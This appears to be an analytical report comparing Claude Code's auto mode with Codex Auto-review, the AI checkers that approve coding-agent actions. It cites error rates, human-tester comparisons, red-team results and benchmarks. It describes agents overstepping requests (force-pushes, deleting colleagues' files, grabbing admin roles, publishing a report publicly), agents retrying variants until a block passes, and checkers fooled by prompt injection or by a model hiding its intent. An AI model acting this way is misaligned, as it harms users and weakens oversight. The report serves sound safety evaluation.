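Anthropic tried two other sets of inputs for the checker. When the checker also received the agent's prose and the tool outputs, it did worse on overeager actions. Anthropic thinks this was because a longer transcript is harder to read and gives the agent's own account more influence. When the checker received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest harmful actions but blocked some actions that users had plainly asked for. Anthropic gives no figures for either version.

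Since then, Anthropic has given the checker more context without passing it the tool outputs. According to Anthropic, as of November 2026, Claude Code itself runs `git status` before a command that could discard uncommitted work and reports to the checker whether any such work exists. Claude Code also checks whether a push would go to a public, private or trusted repository. Users can add notes to a tool's result through a hook.

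The checker also receives `CLAUDE.md`, a file of standing instructions for the project, which provides context about what is normal in that project. But if the user downloaded the repository, someone else may have written the file, so planted text could reach the checker through it.

The checker ignores the agent's prose, so it can block a harmful action even when the agent has concealed its reasons. It can't catch an agent whose actions look harmless but whose written reasoning reveals a harmful aim. Anthropic regards monitoring that reasoning as a separate, complementary safeguard.

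### The two-stage trade-off

A checker can make two kinds of error. Its miss rate is the share of actions it should stop but allows, and its false-block rate is the share of permitted actions it stops. Anthropic tested the first version of auto mode on three sets of actions:

- 10,000 real tool calls from its employees' sessions, to measure false blocks;
- 52 real overeager actions, which an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards;
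- 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data to an outside party, many of them disguised.

| | False blocks, real tool calls | Misses, overeager actions | Misses, synthetic data theft |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter and reasoning stage | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage considers only actions that the filter has flagged, so it can release them but can't add new blocks. Adding this stage therefore reduces false blocks but risks more misses. Judging from the table, it released about 95% of the filter's false alarms, but also about 11% of the overeager actions and 4% of the data theft attempts that the filter had caught.

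Whether the reasoning stage is worth adding depends on how common harmful actions are. Suppose 10 in every 10,000 reviewed actions are overeager. The filter alone would miss 0.7 of them on average and block about 850 harmless actions. With the reasoning stage, auto mode would miss 1.7 and block about 40 harmless actions, so it would let through one more harmful action but make about 810 fewer false blocks.

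Even then, about 40 of the 48 blocks would be mistakes, because harmless actions are so much more common.

The arrangement also saves computing time. Most actions pass the filter, so the model rarely has to reason at length. When it does, it can reuse most of the filter's processing because the inputs to the two stages differ only in the final instruction.

The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it comes from only 52 actions, nine of which were missed. Its 95% confidence interval is roughly 9% to 30%. The filter's 6.6% doesn't correspond to a whole number of actions out of 52, so it may be an average over several runs.

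The test may also have been too easy. Anthropic tuned the filter on the same 52 actions, which may have improved its score. The set contains only actions that somebody noticed, and unnoticed actions may be harder for a model to catch too.

Anthropic says that whether 17% is acceptable depends on what auto mode replaces. It considers auto mode a substantial improvement over bypass mode, but arguably worse than carefully approving every action. It advises against replacing careful human review with auto mode on high-stakes infrastructure.

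A false-block rate of 0.4% can still affect many sessions. If each reviewed action independently had that chance of being wrongly blocked, a session with 100 reviewed actions would have a 33% chance of at least one false block. Anthropic says that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto since mid-May 2026 had included a block, and presents this as evidence that the checker was useful. But false blocks alone would produce that figure if a typical session had about 26 reviewed actions, so the figure doesn't show that the blocks were justified.

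### Mistaking a request for consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker correctly identified the force-push, deletion or infrastructure change as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to.

A user who says "clean up the PR" may want a clearer description or fewer commits in the pull request. The agent might decide to force-push as a way to clean it up, but the user didn't mention force-pushing and may not know that a colleague's work is on the branch. The checker can make a similar mistake if it treats the user's approval of a comparable action earlier in the session as approval of the new one.

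Checkers are prone to the same error with deletions. A checker looking for consent will find it in "Remove the old test data," because the user clearly asks the agent to delete something. But the request doesn't specify what the agent may delete. If the agent chooses a database that other teams share, the checker has to determine whether the user agreed to delete that particular database.

A stricter checker would make fewer of these mistakes but would also block more actions that people had asked for in ordinary, imprecise language, since few users name every branch they want removed. Anthropic tried to fix the problem by changing the checker's instructions, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

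The comparison is easier when the request sets a limit. In an example from Anthropic's own use, a user asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data. Claude tried to use a cloud role with full administrative control, and auto mode blocked it because the role granted far more access than the user had requested.

### What happens after a block

Auto mode lets the agent continue after a block, because stopping for every false block would make long tasks impractical. After a false block, the agent usually retries once and finds another way to do the work.

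The agent might try variations of a harmful action until the checker approves one. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of passing, the agent would succeed within three attempts about 43% of the time. The real chance may well be lower, because the checker can see the earlier attempts and the agent is instructed not to work around a block. Auto mode limits this risk by going back to permission prompts after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

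These limits work differently when Claude Code runs from a script with nobody there to answer. In March, reaching a limit ended the run. As of November, according to Anthropic, Claude Code refuses the action and lets the agent keep working. A script can therefore finish other parts of its task, but repeated blocks no longer stop an agent that is behaving badly.

If the check fails or returns an unreadable answer, Claude Code refuses the action, so an outage can slow the agent down but doesn't let unreviewed commands through.

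### How Codex's Auto-review works

OpenAI applies its checker at the edge of the sandbox, where the agent has to request an escalation. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the Codex documentation as of May 2026, calls the feature a "reviewer swap, not a permission grant". It sends requests to a separate agent, called the reviewer, that would otherwise go to the user:

- shell commands that need to run outside the sandbox;
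- network connections that the sandbox or a policy blocks;
- edits outside the permitted folders;
- calls to app or MCP tools that need approval;
- visits to a new website in Codex's browser tool.

Permission for Codex to operate a desktop app still comes from the user. Under the approval policy `never`, there is nothing to review.

According to Trębacz and colleagues, the reviewer is a separate agent because OpenAI optimises the main agent to finish the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval as another obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether one action should run. At launch, it used GPT-5.4 Thinking at low reasoning effort.

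The reviewer receives the exact request and a condensed transcript containing the user's messages, the agent's visible messages, and relevant tool calls with their outputs. It doesn't receive the agent's hidden reasoning. It can look up more information using read-only checks, though it rarely does.

In its policy, OpenAI tells the reviewer to block actions that would send private data to untrusted destinations, search for credentials, broadly weaken security, or risk serious irreversible damage. OpenAI says that in its own setup, the reviewer can approve a high-risk action if the user has authorised it clearly enough. The policy is public, and organisations can adapt it.

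When the reviewer refuses a request, Codex passes the reviewer's explanation to the agent and tells it not to pursue the same outcome by another route. The agent must find a materially safer alternative or stop and ask the user. Codex ends the agent's turn after three refusals in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews in that turn.

A user who disagrees with a refusal can approve that exact action for one retry. The retry still goes to the reviewer, which considers the user's approval but can refuse again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of block. The user then has less authority than at an ordinary permission prompt.

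### Where the 200-fold drop comes from

Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often with Auto-review than with manual approval. Their snapshot of 10,000 internal actions, mentioned earlier, shows where the figure comes from:

| Stage | Actions | Outcome |
|---|---:|---|
| All actions | 10,000 | 9,280 stay inside the sandbox; 720 need approval |
| Reviewed | 720 | 713 approved; 7 refused |
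| Refused | 7 | 4 continue by a safer route; 3 stop for the user |

Auto-review reduced the interruptions from 720 to three:

720 ÷ 3 = 240

OpenAI's "roughly 200x" is this result, rounded down. It depends on the very small number of actions that stopped for the user. The drop would have been 180-fold with four such actions and 360-fold with two.

OpenAI's other figures give a similar result. The reviewer approved 99.1% of escalated requests in a larger sample, and the agent recovered from more than half of refusals by itself. Fewer than half of the 0.9% refused would therefore reach the user, or less than one in about 220 escalated requests.

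The drop also depends on how many prompts the user saw before Auto-review. Someone who had already stored allow rules for routine commands would have seen fewer than 720, so Auto-review would remove fewer.

The sandbox lets 92.8% of the actions run without a review request. OpenAI advises users who see many routine reviews to adjust the boundary, for example by adding a specific folder or a narrow rule for `cargo test`, which runs a project's tests. It warns against a rule for all commands beginning with `python`, because that can let commands skip the reviewer.

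A reviewer that approved everything would never interrupt the user at all, so the 200-fold figure says nothing about safety.

### What OpenAI's tests measured

To measure safety, OpenAI tested how often the reviewer refused harmful requests. It used synthetic cases because its internal traffic contained too few dangerous ones. Trębacz and colleagues report three results:

- The reviewer refused 90.3% of overeager actions, which included unintended data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations.
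- It refused 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data.
- It caught 96.1% of the harder cases in a test called MonitoringBench, where a case counted as caught if the reviewer would have refused any of the agent's actions.

OpenAI's 99.3% figure excludes destructive deletions and data tampering. With those included, the rate was 90.2%. Trębacz and colleagues say the reviewer allowed most of the additional cases because it did not judge them serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed. Some of the decisions counted as misses in the 90.2% figure may therefore have been reasonable.

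OpenAI doesn't give the number of cases in these tests, so readers can't calculate the uncertainty as they can for Anthropic's 52.

The 99.1% approval rate is the share of requests approved by employees in March 2026 that the reviewer also approved. The reviewer disagreed with the employee on the other 0.9%. The employee may sometimes have been wrong, so the share of false blocks was probably somewhat below 0.9%. OpenAI also gives an "effective" approval rate of 99.93%, but this includes actions that stayed in the sandbox and never reached the reviewer.

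OpenAI cautions that Auto-review does not guarantee security. In its own red-teaming, people and automated attackers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands. Auto-review is also not meant to stop a model that is strategically hiding its intentions. Such a model could make a harmful request look harmless, or do damage through actions inside the sandbox, which Auto-review does not check.

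OpenAI therefore uses Auto-review alongside other controls. For agents that run continuously, these controls are sandboxing, separate identities, and monitoring.

### The two designs compared

The table shows how auto mode worked in November 2026 and Auto-review in May 2026.

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What reaches the checker | Most actions except reads and project edits | Requests to go beyond the sandbox, and tool calls that need approval |
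| What the checker receives | User's messages, most tool calls, `CLAUDE.md` and some facts from Claude Code | User's messages, agent's visible messages, tool calls and tool outputs |
| After a refusal | Agent looks for another way | Agent looks for a safer way or asks the user |
| After repeated refusals | Returns to permission prompts | Ends the turn |

In the earlier example of a bug fix in 33 actions, auto mode would review eight commands and Auto-review only two.

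The difference matters if the agent tries to delete uncommitted work in the project folder. Claude Code's checker would review the deletion, but Codex's sandbox permits it. Codex's design does better if a test script run by `npm test` tries to upload the user's data, because its sandbox blocks the connection, while Claude Code's checker may have only the routine test command to review.

Claude Code users can get both kinds of protection by turning on its optional sandbox. As of November 2026, when the sandbox is on, the agent lists the hosts a command needs to reach, and the checker reviews the list with the command. Approval opens those hosts for that command only.

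The two checkers also have different weaknesses because they receive different information. Codex's reviewer can read a tool output to confirm that job abc123 belongs to the user, but an attacker may have planted text in that output. Claude Code's checker avoids this risk because it doesn't see tool outputs, but it has to judge the cancellation without that evidence. Anthropic's finding that extra context made its checker worse may not hold for other models. OpenAI found that more powerful models were better at recognising risks and what the user wanted.

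Auto-review's 9.7% miss rate on overeager actions isn't comparable to auto mode's 17%. OpenAI tested Auto-review on synthetic cases, while Anthropic tested auto mode on real ones, and each company decided for itself what counted as overeager.

### Changes since launch

Both companies have changed their checkers since publishing these results. Auto mode's checker originally ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but by November 2026 the default was Sonnet 5, and users could choose another model. After the safety organisation Apollo Research tested the checker with synthetic attacks, Anthropic strengthened it, and its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

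*Claude Code Auto Mode*, a practitioner's reference note, reports two more changes in September. On September 19, Anthropic began running the checker on its own servers by default and stopped charging for reviews on the plans where it still did. On September 22, Claude Code stopped retrying actions that the safety check had declined.

In May, Auto-review was optional, and Codex sent approval requests to the user by default. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review around the end of July. Codex version 0.146.1, released on August 5, introduced safer review defaults for models with strong cybersecurity skills (Vaughan, 2026). Two days later, OpenAI added a command-line option, `--approve-for-me`, that lets users turn on Auto-review without editing the settings file (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI v0.147.0*).

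Codex's usage reports list the reviewer as a separate model, `codex-auto-review`. In *What triggers codex-auto-review, why is its usage so high*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user asked why it was generating so many turns and whether they counted against paid usage. Each review requires another model call, so an agent that often needs to leave its sandbox uses more computing time.

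## Is automatic review safer than a person clicking through prompts?

In a test Anthropic published in August 2026, Claude Code's permission checker caught 89% of plainly dangerous commands, while people caught 14%. Two academic studies tested harder cases, in which the agent breaks a limit the user never stated, and found that checkers approved most of those actions. Neither study included people, so the studies don't show whether a user at a prompt would have done better.

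### The test with 1,053 people

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

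Anthropic also measured how many of the same commands auto mode would block. It published the totals and the number of cases in which only one of the two said no, and the other cells follow by subtraction:

| | Checker blocked | Checker allowed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding human review to the checker would have stopped six more commands, raising the total from 937 to 943. The gain was small because people refused only 5% of the commands that the checker allowed, compared with 15% of those it blocked.

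People also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the checker's rate stayed flat. This fits habituation, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the dangerous prompt appeared at random points. If it didn't, part of the drop may come from quick, careless testers, who would have reached their fiftieth prompt sooner.

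### Doubts about the comparison

The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had nothing to lose if a command deleted it. A developer with a week of uncommitted work in the folder might read the prompts more carefully. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful. Results depend heavily on the set-up. In the experiment on user-written permission policies, participants who reviewed actions one by one refused about 60% of the overreaching ones.

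The dangerous commands also came from the vendor, not from the agent's own work on the task. A checker compares each action with what the user asked for, so an unrelated command should be among the easiest to catch. A real overeager action grows out of the task and looks more reasonable. In Anthropic's March test on 52 real overeager actions, the checker missed 17%, compared with 11% here.

Anthropic also did not report how often the testers and the checker refused harmless commands in these sessions. A tester who refused everything would have scored 100%. The checker probably did not reach 89% by blocking indiscriminately, since its false-block rate on employees' tool calls was 0.4%, but that figure comes from an earlier version and different tasks.

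Anthropic set out to test whether auto mode was "as safe or safer than an average user clicking through prompts". That is a fair standard for choosing a default setting, since the default applies to average users. But it isn't enough for a careful engineer who reads every command to decide whether to stop reading them.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic's second comparison uses real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review. It includes only sessions from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

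At a severity of 7 or more, roughly the level of deleting rows from a production database, 6.3% of manually approved sessions contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Anthropic says the gap held at every severity level it tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on what the pipeline flags. If both modes had the same number of sessions and 100 in each did serious harm, the modes would be equally dangerous. But if the pipeline flagged 1,590 manual sessions and 4,170 auto mode sessions, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%. The pipeline might flag more auto mode sessions if, for example, it also flagged harmful attempts that the checker had blocked. Anthropic hasn't published the number of sessions or the criteria for flagging them.

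Users also chose their own mode, since auto mode was still an optional preview in May and June. Some people avoid it for risky work, like the Gusto engineer who turns it off when working on production infrastructure. If many users do the same, manual sessions will contain more serious harm simply because they involve more systems where serious harm is possible.

Some biases may have the opposite effect. People tend to use auto mode for longer tasks, which give the agent more chances to do damage in a single session. Some of the harmful actions in "manual" sessions may have run without a prompt, because about half of active command-line users had created an allow rule for shell commands. The 6.3% therefore describes manual approval as people had set it up, including their allow rules, rather than a person reading every command.

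### Tests by outside companies

Anthropic also paid for or arranged two tests in which outsiders attacked the checker. Neither compared it with a person.

Apollo Research spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had worked, and Anthropic strengthened the checker, mainly by giving it more information about the environment. Apollo then tried a second set that Anthropic had not seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Because Anthropic couldn't tune the checker to the second set, the improvement probably extends to other attacks of the same kind.

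Anthropic commissioned the other test from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as data theft or financial fraud.

| Product and setting | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---:|
| Claude Code, auto mode, with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | 0% |
| Claude Code, bypass mode, average of recent models | 0.09% |
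| Codex, Auto-review, with GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% |
| Codex, full access, with GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% |

In Claude Code, the models resisted almost every attack even in bypass mode, which has no checker, so we can't infer much about the checker from that result. In Codex, the attack success rate was about 70% lower with Auto-review than with full access. Full access also turns off the sandbox, so part of that difference may be due to the sandbox rather than the reviewing model.

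Ten runs of one scenario aren't independent tests, and if each scenario counts only once, no successes in 72 scenarios is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4%. Trajectory Labs also connected both products to a browser through its own software, so the test left out the safeguards in the companies' own browser extensions. The Codex figures are for version 0.144.5, from July. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review about a week before Anthropic published the results, and Anthropic notes that the new version could change the results.

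Willison accepted that auto mode was better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but he wanted more independent confirmation of the prompt injection results. He described a malicious software package with instructions for the agent to download model files before running the tests. The download tool steals the user's data. He couldn't see how any version of auto mode would stop this. A person reviewing the prompt would probably not stop it either, because the command looks like routine setup.

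Crosley writes in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that later that month, the researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack that got through auto mode in 60% to 80% of a small number of runs. Rehberger was told in reply that the real boundary is operating-system isolation combined with control of outgoing network connections.

### Limits that nobody stated

A developer asks an agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The developer means only their own files but doesn't say so, and the agent also tries to delete a colleague's files in that range. The command doesn't look dangerous, and it fits the request as written.

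*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces AmPermBench, a benchmark of 128 tasks that involve cancelling jobs, restarting services, cleaning up stored files and deleting branches. In each task, the user's goal is clear, but the request leaves open which objects the agent may touch, how far the effects may spread or how much risk is acceptable.

In a spring 2026 test of Claude Code's auto mode, 81.0% of the actions that should have been stopped went through. One reason was that the checker doesn't review edits to project files, which made up 36.8% of all the actions that changed something. When the usual command for a task was missing, the agent often edited the file that recorded the system's state instead. This may happen less in a real company, where job queues and file stores are usually behind a server. Even among the 160 actions it did review, the checker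 missed 70.3% of the harmful ones and blocked 31.9% of the permitted ones.

Ji and colleagues don't present this as a contradiction of Anthropic's 17%, since they chose deliberately ambiguous tasks and Anthropic used real sessions.

In November, Yang, Zhou and colleagues ran the same 128 tasks in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, a coding agent from Alibaba, for *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (2026). They set Codex to have its reviewer check commands that change things inside the sandbox, which it doesn't normally do. They used a fixed answer for each task, listing the objects the agent may change, whereas the earlier study relied on labels from a language model. They then resubmitted the recorded actions to the checkers, with a sentence added to the user's request that stated the limits.

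| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved | Permitted actions blocked | Out-of-scope actions approved, limits stated | Permitted actions blocked, limits stated |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) | 8% | 2% |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) | 20–26% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) | 20% | 2% |

With the original requests, the checkers did not clearly distinguish out-of-scope actions from permitted ones. Claude Code's checker blocked 46% of the out-of-scope actions and 37% of the permitted ones, a difference that could easily be chance. The other two blocked permitted actions slightly more often than out-of-scope ones. The verdicts were also unstable, with Claude Code's checker missing 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions on three passes.

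The checkers' misses came more from a lack of information than from weak models. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. A stronger model can't recover a rule that is missing from both, and when Yang and colleagues substituted stronger models in Codex and Qwen Code, the number of misses rose slightly. In Claude Code, misses fell from 10 to 1, but only because the stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, refused to answer the second-stage questions and the product treats a missing verdict as a block. On another set of tasks, Claude Code's false blocks rose from 23 to 134 out of 224.

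Giving the checkers more context didn't help by itself either. Yang and colleagues reconstructed a common checking procedure and ran it with nine models. When they added the outputs of the agent's tools, the overall miss rate rose from 58% to 62%. A checker can learn from those outputs that a file belongs to a colleague and still not know whether the user cares.

One of the short added sentences permitted the agent to delete only files in the development environment that belonged to a user called alex and to one component of the software. When the request included such a sentence, the checkers missed far fewer out-of-scope actions and also blocked fewer permitted ones, so they weren't just stricter.

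Most of the misses that remained have one of two explanations:

- The command contained only an identifier, such as a job number, and the checker couldn't see whose job it was. Claude Code and Qwen Code withhold tool outputs from their checkers. In the common procedure, adding the outputs once the limits were stated cut misses on job cancellations from 60% to 4%.
- Codex's reviewer recognised that the user hadn't authorised the action but approved it anyway because the likely damage was small. In one run it approved 16 of 30 actions that it had rated as poorly authorised and medium-risk. It blocked all 46 that it had rated as poorly authorised and high-risk.

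Stating the limits changed the agents' behavior even more than the checkers'. When the agents repeated all the tasks with the extra sentence, none attempted an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. With the original requests, 13 of Claude Code's 128 tasks had ended with an out-of-scope change, as had 54 of Codex's and 24 of Qwen Code's.

The study has weaknesses. Its sentences came from the answer key, so they were complete and correct, whereas a real user would forget things. The tasks come from one benchmark that leaves the limits out on purpose. In Claude Code, Yang and colleagues tested the checker that runs through the user's own copy of the program, but Anthropic has been moving reviews to its servers. The study also covered few actions, especially for Claude Code, where the true miss rate on such tasks could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to three-quarters.

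These approvals also weren't all clear mistakes. Most developers would agree that an agent shouldn't delete a colleague's files without being told to. But a request to clean up old files less clearly excludes those of a neighbouring component, and a human reviewer without the answer key might approve deleting them too.

### How both results can hold

A checker can recognise some harmful actions without knowing anything about the user. In one case inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. In another, Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 containers and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. Auto mode blocked both. Hardly any user would have wanted either action, so the checker needed only the command and the general rules.

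The dangerous commands in the tester study were of this kind. In the benchmark tasks, however, whether an action was harmful depended on a fact only the user knew. This gives the user an advantage over any checker, but only if the user reads the prompt and understands what the command will affect.

The two sets of results allow a rough calculation of how much that advantage is worth. Let *o* be the share of harmful actions that are obviously dangerous, and *h* the share of the others that a person would catch:

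checker catches: 0.89*o* + 0.46(1 − *o*)

person catches: 0.14*o* + *h*(1 − *o*)

Even if the person catches every breach of their own unstated limits (*h* = 1), the checker stops more harmful actions overall when *o*, the share that are obvious, is above about 42%. If users state their limits, the checker's catch rate for breaches of those limits rises from 46% to 92%, and the break-even value of *o* falls to about 10%.

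People who approved 86% of obviously dangerous commands are unlikely to be perfect on subtle ones, so the real break-even point is probably lower. But the 46% makes the checker look better than it is, because the checker also blocked more than a third of the permitted actions in the same tasks. Nobody has published a value for *o*, and it surely differs between a student's project and a company's shared servers.

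A command can do harm that neither a checker nor a person could detect from its text, even when the user has left no limits unstated. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two such commands that users had requested and auto mode allowed. One ran a compiled deployment tool that also overwrote a source file, and the other ran a database migration that also deleted three tables.

The paper's remedy is to run the command in a sandbox first and give the checker a short report of what changed. In the second case, the report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, which was enough to justify a block. The agent then backed up the database and ran only the migration script. In the paper's tests, the median approval took 3.2 seconds, about the same as without the report. A person could also use such a report, which would be easier to judge than a line of shell code.

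### The case for keeping people involved

Wang, Li and Tian argued in May 2026 that security decisions about agents can't do without people. By human participation they mean writing rules and setting boundaries as well as answering prompts. Wang and colleagues give five reasons:

- Users' requests are imprecise, so a model that checks actions against a request is using a vague standard.
- Some of the missing information exists only in the user's head, and no model can supply it.
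- A checker is itself a language model, so an attacker who can manipulate the agent may be able to manipulate the checker too.
- A rule that the user writes, such as one allowing reads only in a project folder, is exact, while a model's guess about what the user wants is not.
- Companies that build agents have all reached the same conclusion in practice.

A survey of 21 agent products as of April 2026 found that 16 let people set boundaries on what the agent can reach, 15 asked for approval while the agent worked, and 14 let people write policies. None used "intent anchoring", in which the product automatically compares each action with the user's original request.

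That count was already doubtful, because Anthropic had released auto mode as a preview, and its checker does compare actions with what the user asked for. By the end of the summer, Claude Code was starting most subscribers' sessions in auto mode, so what companies do now at least partly supports the opposite view. Auto mode still works within deny rules and other limits that people have set, and it returns to the user after repeated blocks.

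The second reason has held up much better, since 132 of the 143 errors came from rules that only the user had and the checker never received. The fourth reason has also gained support, because adding one explicit sentence helped more than using a stronger model.

The evidence on the third is mixed. Rehberger's attack shows that people can still get harmful actions past auto mode, and Wang and colleagues argue that the danger grows as models become more capable. But in the Trajectory Labs test, the newest Claude models resisted almost everything without any checker.

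They criticise current permission prompts, writing that users become "OK-button machines" and that a single request to reorganise a program's login code can trigger dozens of prompts. They answer the objection that people can't keep up by comparing prompts with browser security warnings, which most users once clicked through. Users began to heed those warnings after researchers simplified the wording, showed them less often and made the safe choice automatic.

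For agents, they propose that a model should look for ambiguities and ask about them before the work starts, while the user is still thinking about the task. In the example of the old experiment files, the agent would ask whose files it may delete. Yang and colleagues recommend something similar, but they didn't measure how often the agent would have to ask. Auto mode, by contrast, currently discourages clarifying questions.

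Having a model write the rules isn't a complete solution either. Wang and colleagues cite a rule-generating system that found only about 71% of the necessary rules. Their argument is therefore strong for deciding what an agent may touch, where the user knows things the product doesn't, but weak for approving commands one at a time, where most users add little.

### Auto mode becomes the default

Anthropic announced on August 7, 2026, that it was making auto mode the default in Claude Code, and the change applied to new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans from August 14. People who had already chosen another default kept it, though Claude Code might ask them once whether they wanted to switch. The company said auto mode was also the default for all its internal use of Claude Code.

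Manual mode at first stayed the default for Enterprise customers, people who pay through the API and people who use Claude through cloud providers such as Amazon. They could opt in to auto mode, and the delay gave administrators time to review the change. According to Anthropic, interactive terminal and VS Code sessions start in auto mode on every plan and provider from version 2.1.283. In late October, the company began extending auto mode to most of its other Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

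Some sessions still start in Manual mode:

- sessions in organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US law on health information;
- non-interactive runs, such as those from a script;
- sessions with a model that auto mode doesn't support;
- sessions in organisations whose administrators have turned auto mode off.

OpenAI has made a different choice for Codex. Trębacz and colleagues introduced Auto-review as "a safer default for deploying coding agents", but OpenAI says approval requests still go to the user by default, and its permissions guide recommends "Ask for approval" for most tasks. This difference affects fewer actions than it might seem, because Codex's sandbox already lets most of them run without approval.

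The new default also affects unattended work. Soldani warns that a scheduled task can run with every credential connected to the account while a checker, instead of a person, approves its actions. A checker that misses one in ten harmful actions may be clearly safer than an inattentive user but still too unreliable for an agent with access to a company's live systems.

Anthropic still recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. Its current documentation says auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and shouldn't replace review of sensitive operations. An earlier version also suggested Manual mode for unfamiliar code.

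A user can follow this advice without approving every command by staying in auto mode and writing ask rules for the few that matter most, such as `git push` or a deployment script. Claude Code will then prompt only for those. With fewer prompts, the user will probably pay more attention to each, as the testers' results early in their sessions suggest. But even early on, the testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands, so the user also needs to know what each command will change and take the time to check it.
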